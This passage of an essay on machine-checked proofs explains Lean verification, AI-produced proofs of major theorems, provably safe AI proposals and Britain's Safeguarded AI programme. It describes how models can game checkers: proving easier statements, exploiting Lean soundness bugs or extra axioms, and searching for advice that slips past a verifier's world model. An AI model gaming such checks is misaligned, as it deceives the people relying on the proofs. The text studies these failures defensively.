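Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". The proof term comes after `:=`. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p first and a proof of q second, so the term swaps the two. The kernel infers that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so the new pair has the type that the statement requires. Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because it has a proof of p where a proof of q belongs.

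Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. People usually use tactics, which are commands that run small search programs to assemble the term. Tactics are complicated and can have bugs, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody needs to trust them, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. For the same reason, nobody needs to trust a language model that writes proofs.

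The last step is to list the axioms, the propositions that a proof takes for granted, with the command `#print axioms`. The theorem above uses none. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms: propositions that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from anything that isn't empty, and one can treat related objects as identical. A checker also has to look for the keyword `sorry`, which fills a gap in an unfinished proof, because a file containing it can still compile with only a warning.

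The kernel has no way to tell whether the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose the home insurer asks a model for a function that computes payouts, with a proof that the payout never exceeds the loss:

```
def payout (loss excess : Nat) : Nat := 0

theorem payout_le_loss (loss excess : Nat) :
    payout loss excess ≤ loss := Nat.zero_le loss
```

The theorem is true, and the kernel accepts it without any axioms, but the function pays every customer nothing. A better specification would require the payout to equal the loss minus the excess when the loss is larger, and zero otherwise. That would rule out this function but still allow a payout for a river flood that the policy excludes.

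A model can also be given a good statement but prove an easier one. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online Lean tools, notes that compiling a file is often not enough to check an AI-generated proof, because Lean lets users define new notation, tactics and axioms, any of which can let a file compile without proving the intended statement. The remedy is to have somebody other than the model write the statement. In the arrangement Rute (2025) described on a Lean forum, one party writes a reference theorem, an untrusted agent supplies a proof, and a tool confirms that the theorem proved has the same type as the reference. A person who knows both Lean and the subject still has to write the reference theorem correctly.

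### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The largest test of this arrangement came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers follow their average density about as closely as possible.

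Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, in about six weeks, and published it as Lean code with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. Alpöge said that he had directed the research, but that the model had surpassed him near the end and the proof contained mathematics he did not fully understand. So no author could vouch for every step, and the code was too long for a referee to read in full.

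A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, issued a joint statement. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it. In the statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), the communities express "full confidence" that the proof is correct and give four grounds.

The first concerns the formal statement of the hypothesis, which Alpöge did not write. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the work behind it the year before. Next, dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. To make sure that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar one, volunteers then put the statement in a separate file that imports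 only Mathlib, and two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly. Finally, several programs checked the exported proof. Checking the export is safer because it contains only data, while a malicious Lean source file could run its own code during compilation and tamper with the checking.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the conclusion had not been added as an assumption. The independent checker nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about three, according to Head Topics. A third, lean4lean, hit a computation limit on five of the 175,187 files and passed them after Sutherland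 raised the limit. He also tried deriving other propositions known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a sensible test of the formal statement because a subtly wrong definition would probably have broken some of those derivations. Separately, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export byte for byte.

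The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, in Sutherland's run, the official kernel was still checking the full export and an end-to-end check was also unfinished. According to ENTER.CO, the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. This hardly weakens the case, since other checkers had finished the full export, but it means the certificate came before the last checks were complete.

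Later scrutiny has found no mathematical error. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found none, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human yet understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI, and the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could win the prize.

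The certificate also covers less than some headlines suggested. The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains a proof of a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and Sutherland's checks covered that proof too. Neither result covers the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians conjecture the same pattern.

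We learn less from a formal proof when people already accept the theorem. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for n above 2. Anthropic (2026) reports 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, with the same three axioms and two external checkers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said the result tells us nothing about mathematics. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem, and number theorists believed him. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the start-up Axiom Math says its agents turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work in algebraic geometry, into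 some 16 million lines of Lean.

### Papers without formal proofs, and with the wrong ones

OpenAI has published mathematical results both with and without machine-checked proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results on old open problems that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts OpenAI released together in October have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results it had not formalised. (Mehta counts 719 manuscripts.) Readers of the unformalised results have to check the proofs themselves, as Hales's referees did.

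Later that month OpenAI announced three more results. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Froese and colleagues' limit on algorithms for neural network verification rests on an assumption of this kind, so the disproof, if correct, could undermine it. Another result concerned the equations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on equations of fluid flow, had held back one of his results in September because its Lean verification had not finished.

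A paper can be wrong even if it has an accepted Lean proof, because the paper and the Lean proof may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The chatbot returned Lean code that compiled, but it had used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but Lean's acceptance does not show that the written proof is correct.

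Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a much more important case. In September OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in a finite time, and released Lean code as a formalisation of the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the code also bound a pressure term by different expressions, with different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct but gives no assurance about the paper's own argument, though they don't claim that argument is wrong.

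Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thought the code accurately reflected a solution of the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. That explanation is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is a problem for a mathematician who plans to use the four-derivative lemma, because nobody has checked that lemma by machine.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can check whether a formal translation is faithful for every mathematical text. Resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is, in their analysis, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm solves. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a person can still compare one short theorem with its formal version. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes doing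 this for results in system identification, the field that estimates models of physical systems from data. An AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the researchers reviewed the formal statements. They think the time saved on checking proofs line by line can be spent on judging whether a result matters.

Checking a whole argument takes more work. *Unit* (2026), which presents a small proof checker, proposes writing one formal definition for each named notion in the text and one formal declaration for each lemma or step, so that a reader can compare them side by side. This requires a longer written proof than usual, and *Unit* offers the comparison as evidence of fidelity, not as a conclusive test. A policy document, such as a set of insurer's rules to be translated into logical formulas, may contain no theorem to compare against.

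### Programs that come with proofs

When an AI's output is a program, a machine-checked proof about it can cover every input the program will ever receive, whereas a check on an ordinary reply covers only that reply.

Lean can express the program, the specification and the proof in one language. With Dafny (a language of its own), Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (based on Ada), the author instead attaches conditions to the code. The tool turns the code and conditions into logical formulas, which it usually passes to an SMT solver, a type of solver also used on neural networks.

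To verify a loop, the tool needs the author to supply an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. Suppose a program adds up a customer's claims one at a time, starting from zero, and the specification requires the final total to equal the sum of all the claims. The invariant is that after i passes, the total equals the sum of the first i claims. The tool must show that the invariant holds at the start, where both sides are zero, and that each pass preserves it. When i reaches the number of claims, the invariant implies the specification. A language model writes the code and the invariants, reads the tool's error messages, and tries again until the tool accepts the result. This approach usually requires trusting more software than Lean does, because no small kernel rechecks the work of the translator and the solver.

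In slides titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean, passed the library's test suite and then proved the code correct. The account comes from Lean's chief architect, but anyone with the code can check the proofs with Lean's kernel. The main theorem is that compressing data at any level and then decompressing it returns the original, for any input smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte).

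That result is strong in that it covers inputs no test suite could, but its specification is weak. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, with a matching "decompressor", would satisfy it. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other people's software. The evidence for those properties still comes from the test suite, so in this project the tests and the proof each provide evidence that the other lacks.

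Benchmarks for verified code mostly supply the specification, which avoids the difficulty of writing one. The newsletter *can we secure ai with formal methods november december 2025* relays the abstract of a benchmark for "vericoding", the generation of verified code from formal specifications. It has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. A model scores by producing code and a proof that the tool accepts, so the benchmark measures whether the model can meet a specification, while the hard part for the insurer may well be writing one.

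Lean's public leaderboard covers hard theorems, not programs. Axiom Math's prover leads it with 264 problems solved. Outside participants submit the solutions, and the site links to the public proofs where they exist, so readers can recheck those scores more easily than they can audit most company claims about AI.

A specification can also fail because its conditions on the input contradict each other, say by requiring a loss that is both above and below the excess. No input then satisfies the conditions, so any program passes. One simple defence is to have the tool produce at least one input that meets them. Another is to write a few deliberately wrong programs, such as the payout function that always returns zero, and confirm that they fail the specification. Both take time from someone who understands the purpose of the code, and some purposes cannot be stated formally.

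### How false theorems have got through

Models have also found ways to get Lean itself to accept false statements. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Its engineers came across the bug the "proof" relies on while using a language model to review code.

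The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. When the function had to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` shortcut runs compiled code and accepts the result as proof. Lean could therefore prove from the definition that the extracted text was empty, and prove with `native_decide` that it was not. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, these two proofs could be used to prove anything, including Fermat's theorem.

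The shortcut adds an axiom that in effect declares the compiler trustworthy, so the kernel was not at fault. When Trail of Bits printed the list of axioms, the extra one appeared in it. An assessor who allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof, but under that rule large computations must run inside the kernel, which is much slower. Rute notes that some benchmarks use extra axioms legitimately, and that a strict checker should trace the axioms itself because the printing command is ordinary user-interface code that may have its own bugs.

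Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because a clean list of axioms doesn't reveal them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always reaches 1.) The proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. As skybrian writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. Comparator didn't protect against this bug, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

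In version 4.34.0, of 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed three more soundness bugs that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one of them with the company's internal models. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "no" for expressions that are equal. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and chained them, so if it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. This made some results depend on the order of earlier checks, and a crafted input could use the inconsistency to prove "False". The developers fixed this by storing each result separately.

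The standard remedy is to check each proof with several kernels written by different programmers. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This reasoning applies much less to attacks than to accidents, and a model that searches for anything the checkers will accept behaves more like an attacker than a careless mathematician. Nanoda did not share the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's release notes record that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof for another kernel bug.

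That is why con-leche and con-ron matter so much in the Riemann case. According to the joint statement, each checker comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that exploited a kernel bug would also have to pass both checkers. Anyone relying on them still has to trust set theory, the compiler and the hardware. Running the checkers takes little computing time, since con-leche checked 17 million lines in three minutes. Writing a checker and proving it sound took more effort, but others can now reuse that work.

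Tools around the kernel can fail to call it. *NanoProof* (2026), which presents an AI prover, describes a bug in Lean REPL, a program that lets a model try one tactic at a time. The original version did not pass each new piece of a proof to the kernel, and it accepted some incorrect proofs. Its developers then made it recheck the whole proof after every step. This removed the false acceptances, but it also caused some valid proofs that branch into cases to be rejected and made the total work grow with the square of the proof's length. *NanoProof* checks only the new piece at each step, so the work grows in proportion to the length. It still runs every finished proof through Lean itself.

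*AXLE* similarly trades strictness for speed. Its fast checker assumes that everything in a file went through the kernel in the normal way, but a file written to deceive can avoid this. The assumption is reasonable when sifting thousands of attempts from a model under development. For a proof that someone will rely on, stricter tools such as comparator are worth the extra time.

### Compiled code and new versions

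The text-cutting bug also matters for verified software. A theorem about a Lean program concerns the program's logical definition, but the computer runs the compiled version. Because of this bug, the two disagreed, so a program with a valid proof could have returned the wrong text to a customer. The same kind of mismatch can arise wherever a verified program calls an unverified operating system or library. Engineers can reduce this risk with verified compilers and libraries, which are expensive, or they can test the compiled program as they would any other. Testing is cheaper, but its usual limits then apply to the parts that the proof leaves out.

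Proofs can also stop compiling when the software around them changes. Lean gets a new version about once a month, and as of 2025 its developers promised no backward compatibility. Version 4.32.0, released on 13 July 2026, replaced the default program for translating one common style of code (Lean, 2026). Changes like that can break a source file even if its mathematics is correct. Similarly, in Dafny and similar tools, a new version of the solver may run out of time on a formula that the old one settled in seconds.

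Freezing the version is simple, but an insurer that had frozen Lean at 4.32.0 in mid-July would have kept a kernel that accepts the Collatz disproof. For finished mathematics, it is better to store the exported proof and run new kernels on it, since the export no longer depends on tactics or notation. Code that is still changing needs its source files repaired with each upgrade. Models can do much of that work, and the kernel will check the repaired proofs, but someone has to make sure the repairs haven't changed the specification.

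## The dispute over what proofs can say about the real world

A proof that a program returns a sorted list concerns only the program and its lists. The claim that a program's advice will not harm a patient also concerns things outside the program, such as the patient's body, their household and the medicines they keep at home. Some AI researchers want proofs of claims like this too. Others think this confuses a mathematical description with the thing it describes.

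### The ambitious case

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using mathematical proof to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. As with Lean, an untrusted AI could write both the programs and the proofs, as long as it doesn't write the checker. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of code.

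The plan goes well beyond software. Processors would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the processor's specification, and DNA synthesisers and drones would operate only with a proof of safety. In one example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone, but the machines they need at every stage will not run.

Most of the deployed programs would be ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. Networks would learn how to do a task, and other tools would then extract the method as code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool extracted a trained network's method for adding numbers and wrote it in Python. A proof in Dafny then showed that the method works for all numbers, not just those in the training data.

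Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. This is right for a fully described machine with a finite number of states, but it doesn't carry over to a patient. If the axioms leave open whether she is allergic to penicillin, some world that fits them contains an allergic patient, so nobody can prove from them that penicillin is safe for her. But she may not be allergic, in which case there is no allergy for an adversary to exploit, even though the proof is missing.

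### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more flexible version, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be absolute or probabilistic. In the probabilistic form it is

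P(violation, given system S and world model W) ≤ δ,

where δ is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Without W, a verifier could only relate inputs to outputs. W extends the guarantee to consequences, and most of the dispute is about W.

Suppose a woman asks a medical AI whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and it says yes. (All the numbers here are invented.) The specification allows a risk of serious bleeding of at most 1 in 5,000. In the world model, the risk is 1 in 1,000 for people who take a blood thinner and 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. Her record lists no blood thinner, but 2% of patients with a record like hers take one anyway. The risk is then

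0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.000118,

or about 1 in 8,500, so the advice passes. The verifier's work was one line of arithmetic. The hard part was finding the numbers and deciding that bleeding was the harm to count.

The sorting routine needs almost no world model. Its specification has two clauses: no item is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains exactly the same items as the input. (Without the second clause, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.)

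Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part. World models range from no model, through simulators learned from data, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels count as strong guarantees, and the lowest of those three is a search whose uncovered portion can be measured.

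### Writing down what harm is

The advice could also hurt the patient in ways other than serious bleeding. It is unclear whether she is harmed if the ibuprofen upsets her stomach but lets her go to work, or if she would otherwise have taken something stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about edge cases. They consider requiring only that a system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but reliably extracting beliefs from a neural network is an unsolved problem.

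The hospital could instead choose a measurable outcome, such as admissions within a month. This may track harm well until a system starts to optimise for it. Advice that persuades sick people to stay at home would also reduce admissions. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be highly accurate.

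This dispute matters little for the sorting routine. The two clauses of its specification cover nearly everything users want from the output, though some will also care about speed or the order of tied items.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what to aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but a proof depends more heavily on getting that statement right. A system trained towards a rough target may still behave sensibly in ordinary cases, and testers can notice when it doesn't. A proof doesn't reveal mistakes in the statement, as with the insurer's payout function that always returned zero.

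### Inexact models and unmeasured patients

Even if harm is defined, nobody has an exact model of a human body. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said some of these proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which is much simpler than a human one. The patient's behaviour is even harder to model, since she may double the dose if her knee still hurts.

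Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system with a safety proof in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, whatever happened in the earlier steps. Suppose an AI adjusts a patient's medicines every day for a year and the world model is wrong one day in 1,000. The guarantee is then only 69%. To reach 99%, the model can be wrong no more than about one day in 36,000. Testing whether it is that accurate requires comparing its predictions with what happens to patients. By the rule of three again, this would take about 109,000 predictions without an error. The proof therefore shifts the testing from the AI to the world model. That can still be worthwhile, because one well-tested model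 could serve many AI systems.

But the calculation is too optimistic if the AI searches for advice that will pass the verifier. Such a search tends to find cases where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary advice understates the danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous long plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything the system might do, while a planner needs one that is right about a single course of action and can correct mistakes on the way. Their better reply is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where other people can dispute them.

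A perfect model of physiology would still require facts about this patient. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people can't deduce from physics and must infer from data. Complete data are a long way off. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which Google researchers helped to produce, takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Safe advice about ibuprofen requires knowing about the blood thinner missing from the patient's record, though not a map of the patient's brain. The sorting proof avoids this problem because it holds for every list, so nobody has to measure anything in advance.

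A conservative world model applies the same idea to patients. The verifier can calculate how high the share taking an unrecorded blood thinner could be before the advice fails, instead of assuming that it is 2%. The limit is about 11%, so the hospital doesn't need the exact share, and a survey of a few hundred patients could probably show that it is lower than that. If the hospital knows nothing about the share, it must allow for the worst case, in which every patient takes one. The risk is then 1 in 1,000 and the advice fails.

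An overly cautious safety requirement can make a system useless. If a self-driving car must be safe whatever other drivers do, it can never go on the road, because they could always act in a way that causes a crash. Engineers can use probabilities where they have good data and assume the worst case elsewhere. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under each.

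A probabilistic guarantee is an average, like the insurer's failure rate. If the woman takes a blood thinner, her risk is five times the limit, even when every number in the world model is correct.

### From the model to the machine

A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". This is the least worrying kind of mismatch, because a new theory of quantum gravity would not change how ibuprofen behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current physics appears completely accurate within certain domains, and a specification can require the system to stay inside them.

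Ordinary mismatches between a proof's assumptions and the real world matter more than unusual ones. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools to check part of the design of its landing system for every permitted input. The check could rule out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or a torn parachute.

Only this objection also affects the sorting routine, and only slightly. The proof covers the program, but a fault in the computer's memory can still put an item out of order. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that comes with its own proofs and detects tampering. One unsolved challenge they list is how to bound the errors that arise from treating a physical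 device as a computation.

A user also has to know that the proof is about the system she is using. Someone who asks a medical AI for advice over the internet could check a proof about a model, but she can't directly confirm that the same model produces the replies. A user of a sorting service wouldn't need to confirm which program she was using, because she could check the returned list herself.

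### Proving less

Most of these objections weaken as the claim narrows. The hospital could replace "will not harm the patient" with three rules. The system must never recommend a dose above the limit in the hospital's drug list, must never recommend a drug that the list marks as conflicting with a recorded medicine, and must refer the patient to a pharmacist if her medicines are missing from the record. These rules concern the system's inputs and outputs. Engineers could prove that a program screening the advice enforces them for every possible record, much as they would prove a sorting routine correct.

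The woman with the unrecorded blood thinner would still be told to take ibuprofen if her record wrongly listed her as taking no medicines. But keeping drug lists and records accurate is an old problem, and hospitals already employ people to work on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for self-driving cars. Engineers can define safety for the car as a whole, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The easier near-term targets they list include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

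Whether such a claim can be proved depends on its exact wording. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, because that claim is about an interface. To prove that it refuses every sequence that could hurt people, they would need the missing knowledge of biology. Similarly, in computer security, a proof that nobody can break into a program needs a model of that program and of what attackers can do. Proving that the program will never damage another system would require modeling every system it might interact with.

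Interface proofs fall well short of Tegmark and Omohundro's hope for an AI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", but engineers already know how to produce such proofs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

*On Controllability of AI* goes further than the objections so far and claims that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. Sceptics often support claims like this with Rice's theorem, which is much narrower. The theorem concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

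No algorithm can tell, for every routine, whether it sorts correctly. For any program P, one can write a routine that runs P, discards the result, and then sorts its list. This routine sorts correctly only if P stops, so an algorithm that could check every routine would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove individual programs correct, as programmers do with sorting routines. Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easy to verify. A verifier can give up completeness and stay sound by rejecting everything it cannot prove.

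The theorem does not prevent verification of a fixed feed-forward network, such as those in ACAS Xu. The network runs each layer once and stops, so the complete methods for ReLU networks always reach an answer eventually, though the problem is NP-complete. A language model that writes a limited amount of text also performs a finite computation. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, which a verifier could try in principle but not in practice.

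Undecidability returns when a system can use tools and loop without a fixed limit. An AI agent that can store files, run code and continue indefinitely can carry out any program, so whether it ever deletes a patient's record may depend on whether some arbitrary program stops. A real computer has finite memory, which makes the question decidable, but every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states to check. Limiting the number of steps is more helpful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

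Rice's theorem has little bearing on the medical case, because even an algorithm that could answer every question about programs couldn't determine what is in the woman's medicine cabinet.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that two of its teams were among the nine chosen to develop such guarantees for fields including infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

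The programme has since dropped or postponed much of this. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to software tools instead.

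ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now builds open-source tools to help large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American defence research programme, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In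 its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, which is a more modest claim than that the system is safe in the world.

ARIA has moved its funding away from fields such as healthcare, where the objections are strongest, to one where they are weakest, though it has not said that it did so because world models proved too inaccurate. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to medical devices and energy grids as the tools mature. She suggests that verification of complex scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That concedes a good part of the sceptics' case, since a consistent model can still be wrong.

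By early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the projects run in eight-week sprints and will test whether AI-assisted proofs can secure industrial-grade critical software. ARIA had not yet reported the answer on its programme page. Among the work on physical systems, the page highlights a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. The page reports no deployed system with a proven guarantee.

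## Control charts applied to model outputs

A hospital that cannot prove its medical AI is safe can still track how often the AI's advice turns out to be wrong and whether that rate changes. Statistical process control requires only a quantity that someone can measure repeatedly, so the hospital can use it without a model of the patient's body.

### Common causes and special causes

Walter Shewhart, who worked on telephone equipment in the Bell System, drew the first control chart in 1924. He reasoned that a process varies for two kinds of reason. Common causes are part of how the process normally works. For example, some questions to the home insurer's chatbot are harder than others, and a model that samples its replies sometimes produces a bad one. Special causes, such as a faulty update or a new policy document that the model misreads, come from outside the normal process. People can find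 and remove a special cause. Variation from common causes has no single source, so reducing it requires a change to the whole system, such as a better model.

Suppose the insurer's staff grade a random 200 of each day's 2,000 replies. At two minutes each, this takes most of a working day. Over the long run 4% are wrong, or 8 on an average day. With only common causes at work, the count still varies, falling between 3 and 13 on about 96% of days. If a manager demands to know why Monday had 5 errors and Tuesday had 12, the staff will probably invent an explanation, since both counts are within the usual range.

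The insurer uses a control chart in two phases. In the baseline phase, it grades replies for a few weeks of normal operation, calculates trial limits and investigates any day that falls outside them. It drops the days whose special cause it has found and removed, then recalculates the limits. In the monitoring phase, it keeps the limits fixed and compares each new day with them.

### Three charts

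A proportion chart plots the share of graded replies that are wrong. If p is the baseline share and n the number graded each day, the limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

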